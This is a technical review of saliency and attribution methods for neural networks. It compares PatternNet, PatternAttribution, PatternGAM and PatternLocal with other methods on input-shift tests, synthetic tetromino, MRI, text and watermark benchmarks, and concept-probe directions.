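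Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only scores that satisfy a set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result. They quote its developers' later advice to ask the user which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. For PatternAttribution, only the covariance condition narrows the choice.

### Shifting the input

The pattern methods do better in a test that changes the numbers fed to the network without changing what it computes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same vector m to every input and adjust the constants in the first layer to compensate:

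new constant = old constant − w·m

The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' maps should also be the same, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compares two three-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. The first was trained on pixel values from 0 to 1. The second receives the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its first-layer biases are adjusted to cancel the shift. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. The gradient, Guided BackProp, PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced the same maps for both. The gradient times the input produced different maps because background pixels changed from 0 to −1 and began to receive credit. LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero failed for a similar reason.

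Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, but only because every pixel had shifted by the same amount. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard instead. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit for every attribution method they tried except PatternAttribution.

This advantage is limited, because Guided BackProp also passed the uniform shift test despite failing the scrambling test, and Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would let many of the other methods pass. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the shift test alongside weight scrambling and the random-vector test as checks on whether an explanation reflects the model.

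Kindermans and colleagues explain PatternAttribution's success by its use of covariances, which don't change when a constant is added to the data. That is correct for the linear pattern, but the value given by their printed formula for a₊ does change, as an earlier example showed. The maps are guaranteed to be identical if the second network reuses the first network's patterns. If it learns new ones, the formula must average y over the active cases instead of all cases, which would make it a true covariance.

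Sixt and colleagues use this corrected version in their power-iteration argument. The printed version adds a multiple of each neuron's average active input to the numerator of its pattern. In layers that follow a ReLU, that average has no negative entries and is probably similar for many neurons, so the printed version would tend to make the patterns even more alike.

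## Benchmarks in which the informative features are known

Scrambling a network's weights or shifting its input can expose a bad heat map, but neither test shows whether a map marks the right pixels. This is hard to check with photographs, because nobody knows for certain which pixels carry information about the class. Researchers can instead make their own images, adding a shape to certain pixels depending on the class and filling the rest with noise unrelated to the class. They then know where the information is, so any importance a map assigns outside the shape is a false-positive attribution, and a program can measure the amount.

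### Linear images with a distractor

Wilming and colleagues, who gave the example of a disease marker that differs between men and women, built images of 8×8 pixels from three components:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

Here y is the class, −1 or 1, and a is the signal's pattern. The distractor has pattern d and random strength ρ, and η is noise correlated between pixels. The signal covers a patch in the upper left and, with the opposite sign, a patch in the lower left. The distractor covers the upper left and the upper right, so the upper-right pixels are suppressors.

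The three λ values add up to 1. Wilming and colleagues set λ₁ to 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08 and split the rest equally between distractor and noise, so even the strongest signal had less than a fifth of the distractor's weight. For each setting, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained logistic classifiers on 800 of them. Accuracy on the remaining images rose from chance level when λ₁ was 0 to nearly perfect when it was 0.08.

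They ignored the signs of the attribution scores and measured performance in two ways. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For PREC90, they set a cutoff so that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels scored below it, then calculated the share of pixels above it that were informative.

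Without a signal, every method scored at chance. As the signal grew, the linear pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution outscored the other methods on both measures, and their scores were close to perfect when it reached 0.08. LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition scored in between. Permutation importance and LRP gave much more importance to the upper-right patch, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower-left patch, which contains the signal without the distractor.

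PatternNet's success here mostly confirms the algebra. For a linear model, PatternNet returns the pattern multiplied by the output, and the designers built the data from a fixed pattern. PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a linear model can differ between images only in scale and sign. This explains why, as Wilming and colleagues observed with some concern, the maps for single images looked like the average map and hardly like the image.

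PatternAttribution found the lower-left patch but gave much less importance to the upper-left one. It multiplies the pattern by the filter, and a good filter probably relies less on pixels that the distractor contaminates. FIRM had the same weakness because, for these data, it divides each entry of the pattern by the pixel's standard deviation, which the distractor increases.

In a harder version, the signal covered only the upper-left patch of eight pixels, and the distractor overlapped it. The pattern methods still performed best, although PatternAttribution's PREC90 varied widely between datasets at the strongest signal. The methods that credit suppressors had much lower PREC90 than before. Part of that drop may come from the measure, because precision at a fixed cutoff tends to fall when fewer pixels are informative.

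### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

A linear benchmark can't show how the methods behave on problems that need a deep network. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) therefore designed four tasks using tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images of 64×64 pixels.

| Task | How the image depends on the class | Informative pixels |
|---|---|---|
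| Linear | A T is added in the upper left, or an L in the lower right | Both places |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes scale the background instead of adding to it | Both places |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other | Both shapes |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L is added at a random position and rotation | The shape in that image |

In the first two tasks both places count because a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

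Clark and colleagues equate the features on this list with those statistically associated with the class, but the two sets differ in the XOR task. No single pixel is associated with the class there, as in the earlier XOR example. The shapes count as informative only because the designers made the class depend on them jointly.

Each task comes with three kinds of background: white noise (in which every pixel is independent), smoothed noise, and photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes neighbouring pixels similar. Suppose the background is 0.7 in one part of an image, and the shape adds 0.1. A pixel inside the shape has a value of 0.8, which could also be background in a bright area. A pixel just outside has a value of 0.7, and subtracting it leaves the 0.1 added by the shape. The outside pixel contains no information about the class, but the network can use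 it to estimate how bright the background is.

The classifiers' accuracy suggests that they took advantage of this. A linear classifier was 89.7% accurate on white noise with a signal strength of 0.03, but reached 100% on smoothed noise with a weaker signal of 0.02.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a network of four dense layers and a convolutional network, and chose signal strengths at which the average accuracy was at least 80%. They then compared sixteen explanation methods with four baselines that ignore the network: two edge-detection filters, random numbers and the image itself. They used three measures:

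- Precision takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are informative ones, and gives the share of them that are informative.
- The earth mover's score reflects how far the importance would have to move across the image to cover the informative pixels evenly.
- Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on informative pixels.

No method was best across the tasks. Scores were usually lower on smoothed noise than on white noise, as the theory of suppressors predicts, and importance mass accuracy fell most clearly for the moving shapes. LIME often produced no sensible map at this image size, though it did better on an 8×8 version of the benchmark.

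The Laplace filter, an edge filter that compares each pixel with its four neighbours, beat nearly every explanation method on the XOR and moving-shape tasks when the background was smoothed noise. The outline of the tetromino is almost the only sharp edge in such an image, so the filter can find the shape without any information about the classes. The explanation methods it beat had access to a network that had solved the task, yet they placed more of their importance outside the shape.

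PatternNet and PatternAttribution kept their advantage on the linear task and were the best methods on the XOR task in the dense network. There are no XOR results for them in the convolutional network because the versions of it that they required often failed to train. PatternNet can succeed on XOR because it runs a separate regression for each hidden neuron, whereas a regression of the pixels on the network's final output would find nothing. Suppose each shape is a single feature, x₁ or x₂, that is either 1 or −1. A network can solve the task with hidden neurons such as x₁ + x₂, which is positive only when both features are 1. Both features rise with this neuron's output, so its pattern, (½, ½), includes both shapes.

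The two methods did not do as well on most of the other non-linear problems, and they did worse when the shapes' positions varied between images than when they were fixed. One likely reason is that a pattern is an average over many images, which blurs shapes that appear in different positions. So the near-perfect scores on linear data are not a good guide to how the methods perform in deep networks.

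The explanation scores also depended on the type of network. With moving shapes on smoothed noise, the dense network was right 99.5% of the time and the convolutional network 100%, but the explanations for the convolutional network were much better. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving-shape results, because the networks needed such a strong signal that the shapes stood out far more than objects usually do in photographs.

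### Brain scans and sentences

Oliveira and others published a more realistic image benchmark in 2024. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe it in *EXACT* as part of a platform where developers can submit explanation methods for testing. The backgrounds are MRI slices from 1,007 healthy adults. Each slice has three to five artificial white lesions, either all round or all irregular, and the network has to classify the slice by lesion shape. The lesion pixels are the informative ones, but the surrounding tissue can act as a suppressor because it helps a network estimate what the brain would look like under the lesion.

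In the study, explanations improved when more of the network's layers were pre-trained and when the pre-training data came from the same collection of scans. The definition of a correct explanation is debatable here, because the lesions' outlines separate the classes. A network could ignore most of a large lesion's interior, and a map that correctly showed this would score lower on a measure that counts the whole lesion as the right answer.

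*GECOBench* applies the same idea to text. Its designers took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The task is to identify the version, so only the altered words are informative. In a harder dataset, only words that refer to the sentence's subject change, so "Aunt" stays the same in all three versions.

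They tested eight explanation methods on versions of the language model BERT that had different parts retrained for the task. Each method's score is the share of importance it assigns to the altered words. Scores were mostly below 0.25 on the harder dataset and often above 0.25 on the other, which has more altered words. Integrated Gradients did best of the eight in every version of BERT, but none of them matched the "Pattern Variant", the covariance score that doesn't use the network.

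The Pattern Variant has an unfair advantage in this comparison because the benchmark defines an informative word as one associated with the label, and the Pattern Variant measures this association directly. Its high score shows that the benchmark works as intended, but does not measure how well anyone can explain BERT.

The low scores of the other methods are also ambiguous. BERT learned many associations between gender and ordinary words from its original training text, and it may still use some of them after retraining. A map that highlights "kitchen" in a sentence about a woman could be a false positive, or it could correctly reflect a stereotype the network uses. Scores improved after retraining BERT's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), and also after replacing BERT with a small attention model trained only on the benchmark's sentences. Both results suggest that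 some of the errors came from the network rather than the explanation methods.

### When an accurate map loses points

The same ambiguity affects all these benchmarks to some degree, because their designers define the right answer from the data, but the trained network they test may not use every informative feature in the data. In the linear images, for instance, a classifier could rely mainly on the lower-left patch, where there is no distractor. An accurate map of that classifier would leave out the upper-left patch and get a lower AUROC.

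PREC90 and importance mass accuracy largely avoid this penalty because they are designed to penalise false positives but not omissions. However, a map that puts all its importance on a single informative pixel gets a perfect importance mass accuracy of 1, even if the network uses hundreds of pixels.

None of the measures accounts for networks that use a suppressor. In the two-feature model, the filter (1, −1) describes exactly what the model computes, but its importance mass accuracy is only 0.5 because half of its importance falls on the uninformative feature. The benchmarks can therefore show that a map is a poor guide to where the information is, but not that it misdescribes the network. Stefan Haufe helped derive the pattern formula and co-wrote the linear, tetromino and text benchmarks, so it isn't surprising that these benchmarks define importance in a way that suits patterns.

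Haufe and colleagues accept that such benchmarks validate methods only partially, because no set of artificial data can cover every feature of real problems. They consider the benchmarks most useful for finding counterexamples. If a method marks empty background as important in a simple image, we have little reason to trust it on a complicated one. But a method that succeeds on tetrominoes may still fail on photographs.

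### Watermarks that mean something and watermarks that don't

Another way to use controlled data is to train networks on different versions of the same photographs and check whether the explanations reflect what each network learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent white watermark. In the *confounded* version, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the *balanced* version, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, using five starting points per split.

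The networks clearly learned different things. This table gives their AUROC as classifiers, multiplied by 100:

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks lost 13 points when the watermark stopped being a clue, while the balanced networks performed about equally well everywhere.

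Clark and colleagues then explained the networks' outputs for the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means that these pixels got no special treatment. The value was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever images the network had learned from. The next table shows how much of the variation in this value each factor explains:

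| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced training or no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 17% |

The watermark's importance was only very slightly higher in confounded networks than in balanced ones. It was highest in networks trained without any watermarks.

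These results undermine a well-known argument for heat maps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and others used LRP on a classifier of horses and cars and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was much more common in one class. Many people took this as proof that heat maps can reveal when a network relies on a spurious clue. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and saw bright watermarks even in networks for which the watermark was no clue. The classification scores separate the confounded networks from the balanced ones far more clearly than the heat maps do.

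Clark and colleagues attribute the effect to visual salience, meaning brightness and sharp contrast. To separate brightness from contrast, they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. These methods multiply by the pixel values, or by their distance from a baseline of zero, so a bright pixel encoded as a small number gets a small score. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to its edges.

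A companion experiment changed the lightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. The AUROC of networks trained on it fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped being a clue. Yet four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. As one would hope, the fifth method, Deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures if the network had learned to use it as a clue, and showed no noticeable change otherwise.

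The study's broader conclusion, that attributions are largely independent of the model, goes further than its evidence. Training without watermarks explained up to a third of the variation. Networks trained this way also performed worse on confounded images, so watermarks did affect their output, and a map that highlighted the watermark may have correctly described this effect. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores. A watermark should count as evidence for a dog in a confounded network but need not in a balanced one, and their measure would not detect this difference.

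They used one type of convolutional network in each experiment, with the default settings for each explanation method, and did not test PatternNet or PatternAttribution. They also did not measure how much importance the methods assigned to the animals, so the watermark may not have been the most prominent feature in every map.

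## Corrections for non-linear models: PatternGAM and PatternLocal

PatternNet and PatternAttribution multiply patterns layer by layer back to the pixels. A distractor that a later layer cancels can still appear in the map, and information from the later layers can be lost. Two methods published in 2025 keep the regression that turns a filter into a pattern, but without a backward pass. PatternGAM applies the regression to models that add up one curve per feature, and PatternLocal applies it to a linear approximation of a network near a single input.

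### Curves instead of weights

A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the weights of a linear model with curves:

g(ŷ) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here ŷ is the prediction, and each fᵢ is a *shape function*, a flexible curve fitted to the data. The function g is fixed in advance. For a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the log-odds, which turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. Some GAMs also include functions of two features.

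Anyone can plot the shape functions, so researchers often treat these models as needing no further explanation. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes a model of deaths in intensive care that uses a small neural network for each curve. The age curve rises fastest above 80, and the systolic blood pressure curve is lowest near 120. According to the paper, such plots show exactly how the model makes its predictions, but they are not causal.

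That is compatible with the objection in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025). The paper warns against inferring from a feature's curve that the feature is associated with the outcome, because the curve may be there to cancel a distractor. Suppose x₁ = y + u² and x₂ = u, where u is unrelated to y. The additive model x₁ − x₂² recovers y exactly, and its curve for x₂ is a parabola with its peak at zero. If y measured the risk of death, a doctor might conclude that values of x₂ near zero are the most dangerous, although x₂ is unrelated to the risk.

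PatternGAM regresses each curve, instead of each feature, on the model's output:

aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ))

In the example, the parabola does not covary with the output, so x₂ gets a score of 0 and x₁ gets 1.

Using the curves also lets PatternGAM detect some features that the linear pattern misses. If patients' blood pressures were spread evenly around 120, and the risk rose equally on both sides, blood pressure would have no covariance with the risk, so the linear pattern would give it a zero. The U-shaped curve does covary with the risk, so PatternGAM would detect the relationship.

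When the model is linear, each curve is a weight times a feature, and aᵢ is the weight times the pattern entry. PatternAttribution uses this same product, so a feature that rises with y can again get a negative score.

Clark and colleagues find these scores hard to interpret because the raw curves can have an arbitrary scale. Two features that are exact copies of y show the problem. The models ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ make the same predictions, but their scores are (½, ½) and (3, −2). PatternGAM therefore adds a logistic regression on one curve at a time, which gives a corrected curve:

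corrected fᵢ(xᵢ) = bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ

The regression can stretch, flatten or invert a curve. A suppressor's curve becomes flat. For the two copied features, an ordinary regression on y gives the same corrected lines for both models.

Clark and colleagues found three kinds of discrepancy in a model that predicts deaths from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records. One feature was a classical suppressor, which the model used although it carried no information about mortality. A "negative suppressor" was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. The third, which they call an indirect cause, predicted mortality on its own, but the full model did not use it. The corrected curves are meant to show how each feature relates to the outcome, so they no longer show how the model computes its prediction.

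The correction can't change a curve's basic shape, which is a problem when the data don't determine that shape. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several ways different shape functions can fit equally well, and advise restraint in calling such models interpretable. Suppose again that both features are copies of y, and y is distributed symmetrically around zero. The model x₁ + x₁² − x₂² also predicts y perfectly. Its curve for x₂ is a parabola that doesn't covary with y, so PatternGAM would flatten it and show no association for a feature that is identical to the target.

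Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of additive models on XAI-TRIS, the benchmark of tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds. They scored the maps with a new version of the earth mover's distance that doesn't penalise a map for leaving out informative pixels. They also introduced PatternQLR, a similar method for polynomial models, and studied COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

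### A linear copy of the network near one input

Most image classifiers are not additive, so PatternLocal first builds a model that the conversion can handle. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, who introduced the method in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, explain an input in four steps:

1. Choose the features. These can be single pixels or *superpixels*, which are groups of neighbouring pixels.
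2. Fit a linear surrogate to the network around the input, usually with LIME. The surrogate's weights are w.
3. Apply the surrogate to the training data to get an output ỹ = w·x for each example. Weight the examples with a *kernel*, a function that gives less weight to examples further from the input.
4. Regress each feature on ỹ, using these weights.

The scores are

a = Covₖ(x, ỹ) / (Varₖ(ỹ) + λ)

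where the subscript k marks a kernel-weighted covariance or variance, and λ is a penalty on large scores. The formula assumes that the features and the output have a kernel-weighted average of zero.

λ changes only the denominator, which is a single number, so it shrinks all scores by the same factor. Rescaling the map, as was done in these experiments, removes this effect. A second version penalises the absolute values of the scores instead of their squares, which can set small scores to zero.

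The regression uses the surrogate's output instead of the recorded label because Gjølbye and colleagues want to explain the network. If step 4 used the labels, two networks would get the same explanation even if they solved the task in different ways or one had learned the wrong thing. The drawback is that PatternLocal cannot correct a surrogate that describes the network badly. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that LIME can fail to detect locally important features reliably even when the features are independent and the computation is exact.

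### An XOR problem with a suppressor

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three features built from independent random numbers s₁, s₂ and d:

x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d)

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, as in the XOR problem. The third feature contains only the distractor, but a classifier needs it to recover s₁ and s₂ from the other two. The best classifier uses the sign of

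(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

Near a given input, the best linear approximation has weights proportional to (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 and d = 0.5, the weights are proportional to (1, 0, −1). This approximation computes x₁ − x₃, which equals s₁, because the sign of s₁ determines the class near this input. Any method that reports these weights gives the suppressor as much importance as the first feature.

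If all three random numbers have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the features has the rows (2, −1, 1), (−1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1) gives (1, 0, 0), so the value for the suppressor, x₃, is zero. This is true at any other input too. The covariance between x₃ and the surrogate's output is the variance of d times w₁ − w₂ + w₃, and the weights always make that sum zero. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

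Martin and Haufe object that PatternGAM and PatternLocal miss interactions because they essentially refit each feature to the target separately. This example shows that the objection doesn't fully apply to PatternLocal. None of the three features is associated with the class on its own, but x₁ keeps its score because PatternLocal relates it to the surrogate's output near one input. In that region s₂ hardly varies, so the interaction looks approximately linear.

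PatternGAM can handle the example another way if the additive model includes functions of two features. Multiplying out the classifier gives x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ − x₃². Only the first term covaries with s₁s₂, so applying the PatternGAM formula to each term gives all the credit to the pair x₁ and x₂.

### How the kernel weakens the correction

Gjølbye and colleagues define the scores with the kernel-weighted covariance but derive the zero using the covariances of the whole dataset. This leaves a gap in the derivation, because the two match only if the kernel is so wide that it gives every example about the same weight.

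They did not publish a calculation with the weighted covariance, but it is short if the data and the kernel are both Gaussian. Multiplying the two gives another Gaussian, whose inverse covariance is the sum of the other two. For a kernel of width h, the weighted covariance is therefore

Covₖ(x) = (Cov(x)⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. With h = 1 and the weights (1, 0, −1), the scores are proportional to (5, 1, −2). The suppressor's score is smaller than in the surrogate but not zero, and the second feature, which the surrogate doesn't use at this input, now gets some credit too. The next table shows the scores for other widths, scaled so that the first feature always gets 1.

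| Kernel width h | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No kernel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.98 |
| Surrogate weights, uncorrected | 1 | 0 | −1 |

PatternLocal's correction vanishes as the kernel narrows. A narrow kernel keeps only examples close to the input, and among these the features look uncorrelated and equally variable, so the filter and the pattern have the same direction. PatternLocal can recognise a suppressor only from how it varies with other features, and this relationship is no longer visible in the examples that remain.

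A very wide kernel has a different problem, because the relation between distractor and features may vary across the data. Suppose the data contain two kinds of image, one with x = (y + e, e) and the other with x = (y − e, e), where y and e have variance 1. Near an image of the first kind, the correct filter is (1, −1), and a regression over images of that kind gives the correct pattern, (1, 0). In the whole dataset, however, the two features are uncorrelated, and the regression gives scores proportional to (2, −1), so the suppressor gets half as much importance as the informative feature.

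The kernel therefore has to be wide compared with the variation within each group of similar images but narrow compared with the distance between groups. Some datasets may have no width that meets both conditions. Even if one exists, it is hard to find without knowing which features are suppressors.

### Results on the tetrominoes

Gjølbye and colleagues could choose the kernel width in their experiments because they knew the true shapes. For each dataset, signal strength and trained classifier, they ran an automatic search of 200 trials over settings that included kernel widths from 0.5 to 30. They kept the settings whose maps of the validation images came closest to the true shapes, then scored the maps on separate test images.

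They tuned every method that has settings with the same procedure, which they say makes the comparison fair. But some methods had much more to gain from tuning than others. PatternLocal had four settings, including the width of LIME's own kernel, and LIME had one. Guided BackProp, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient had none. The results therefore show how well PatternLocal can do with good settings. A user with real photographs or scans should expect worse results, because they have no true map to tune against.

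With a dense network and single pixels as features, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on the XOR task. It also did so on shapes with random positions and rotations, except when the background was smoothed noise, where two edge filters that don't use the network did as well or better.

The comparison did not include PatternNet or PatternAttribution. Gjølbye and colleagues mention the weaknesses of these methods on non-linear tasks, but the two were the best methods for dense networks on the XOR task in the original XAI-TRIS experiments, so it is unclear how much PatternLocal improves on them in that setting.

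Another experiment gives the most direct evidence that PatternLocal handles suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues fixed the signal strength in the XOR task and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise, which creates suppressors. As the share of smoothed noise rose, the other methods got worse but PatternLocal remained stable, so its lead over LIME grew.

Suppressors can't account for the whole improvement, though, because the maps also looked much better than LIME's on white noise, which contains no suppressors. LIME has to estimate 4,096 weights for these images, and its maps are noisy. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the training data probably removes some of this noise, since the pixels of a tetromino vary together and the background pixels don't. Consistent with this, LIME improved markedly when Gjølbye and colleagues replaced the pixels with a smaller number of combined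 features.

### Results on brain scans

The lesion benchmark, which used artificial lesions in real MRI slices, was harder for PatternLocal. Each slice had 16,384 pixels and there were only 2,500 training images, so Gjølbye and colleagues used superpixels for PatternLocal and LIME. The model being explained was a convolutional network with more than 90% accuracy.

The table gives two error measures, the earth mover's distance (EMD) and the importance mass error (IME), which is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

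| Method | EMD, all scores | IME, all scores | EMD, above 0.9 | IME, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
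| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

When all scores count, PatternLocal is second to last on both measures, ahead of only LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect this is because many superpixels get moderate scores. They consider the comparison with a cutoff more realistic, since people often look only at the most important superpixels. With the cutoff, PatternLocal has the lowest EMD, but five methods still have a lower IME. About 17% of its remaining importance falls on lesions, compared with about 46% for Integrated Gradients.

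Gjølbye and colleagues point out that the gradient-based methods' IME varied greatly from slice to slice, because the few pixels above the cutoff were in the right place only about half the time. This criticism is fair, but the EMD has its own bias. Each slice contains several lesions, and the EMD penalises a map for every lesion it misses, so a map with one bright pixel inside a lesion has a perfect IME but a poor EMD. PatternLocal kept an average of 2.5 superpixels per slice, which can cover much more of the lesions than a few pixels.

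The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong. On the brain scans, it holds for only one measure at one cutoff. PatternLocal did better than LIME in all four columns, though only slightly when all scores are counted.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tried the method on EEG recordings of people imagining movements and describe the explanations as physiologically plausible. This is encouraging but does not verify the explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs representative training data near each input and works best when images are aligned, as medical scans usually are. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel can show an animal in one picture and the sky in the next, so a regression across pictures has little meaning.

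### Problems beyond suppressors

Follow-up work in 2026 examined problems that neither method was designed to solve. For example, Clark and colleagues found that several explanation methods tend to highlight watermarks that carry no information about the class. They did not test PatternGAM or PatternLocal.

A covariance step could make this problem worse. Suppose one feature is the signal y, with variance 1, and another is the brightness of a watermark, with variance 100 and no relation to y. If the surrogate gives the signal a weight of 1 and the watermark a weight of 0.1, regressing each feature on the surrogate's output gives the signal a score of 0.5 and the watermark a score of 5. The model responds to the watermark a little, but the size of the watermark's score mostly reflects how much its brightness varies.

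Clark and colleagues also tested whether whitening the tetromino images would reduce the influence of suppressors. Whitening changes the model's inputs, whereas PatternGAM and PatternLocal leave them unchanged and correct the explanation afterwards.

Martin and Haufe's causal version of Shapley values, cc-Shapley, tries to keep interactions without giving credit to suppressors. For each set of other features S, it computes how much feature j changes the expected target:

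E[y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)]

Here do(S) means setting those features instead of observing them. In an example that Clark and colleagues highlight, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. But the cc-Shapley formula uses the target where PatternLocal uses a surrogate's output. As Martin and Haufe define it, cc-Shapley therefore explains the target rather than what a particular network computes.

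## Concept directions inside networks

Filters and patterns also differ inside a network, where the features are the activations of a hidden layer. Researchers often look for a direction in these activations that represents a human-named concept, such as a ruler in a photograph or the truth of a sentence. They usually collect examples with and without the concept, train a linear classifier (a *probe*) to tell the two sets of activations apart, and take its weights as the concept direction. These weights are a filter, so the activations may move in a different direction when the concept appears.

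*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which draws on work by Haufe and Kindermans, calls the filter a concept's decoding direction and the pattern its encoding direction.

### The pattern of a probe

Let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations with and without the concept, and let C be the covariance within each group. Linear discriminant analysis gives the probe

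w = C⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

Converting this filter to a pattern cancels the inverse, as it did for input features. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the exact result for the total covariance. If a share p of the examples contains the concept,

Cov(x)w = (1 + p(1 − p)D)(m₁ − m₀)

where D is the number (m₁ − m₀)ᵀC⁻¹(m₁ − m₀). The pattern of the probe therefore points along the *mean difference*, m₁ − m₀.

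In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) find the same direction without training a probe. They regress each activation on the concept label. If the label is 0 or 1, the slope is the difference between the average activation with the concept and without it. They call the resulting direction a pattern-CAV, after the established term "concept activation vector", and call a probe's weights a filter-CAV. The mean difference describes how activations vary with the label, so it is exactly the pattern of a discriminant probe but only approximates the pattern of other probes.

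### Rotating the distractor

Pahde and colleagues adapted the two-feature example of Kindermans and colleagues to activations. The concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, both entries contain independent noise of variance σ², and a distractor of variance 1 runs along (sin θ, cos θ). The pattern is (1, 0) at every angle θ, whereas the filter that best suppresses the noise is proportional to

(1, −sin θ cos θ / (σ² + cos² θ))

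If σ² is 0.1, the filter is 40° away from the concept direction when θ is 45°, and 56° away when θ is about 73°. When θ is 90°, the filter points in the concept direction again. The distractor then has the same direction as the concept, so no filter can cancel it.

Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression favors the filter with less variance when two filters separate the group averages equally well. They prove a similar result for hard-margin support vector machines (SVMs), which maximize the gap between two groups. That proof is less useful because it requires a large sample, and with Gaussian noise the groups eventually overlap as the sample grows, leaving no gap to maximize.

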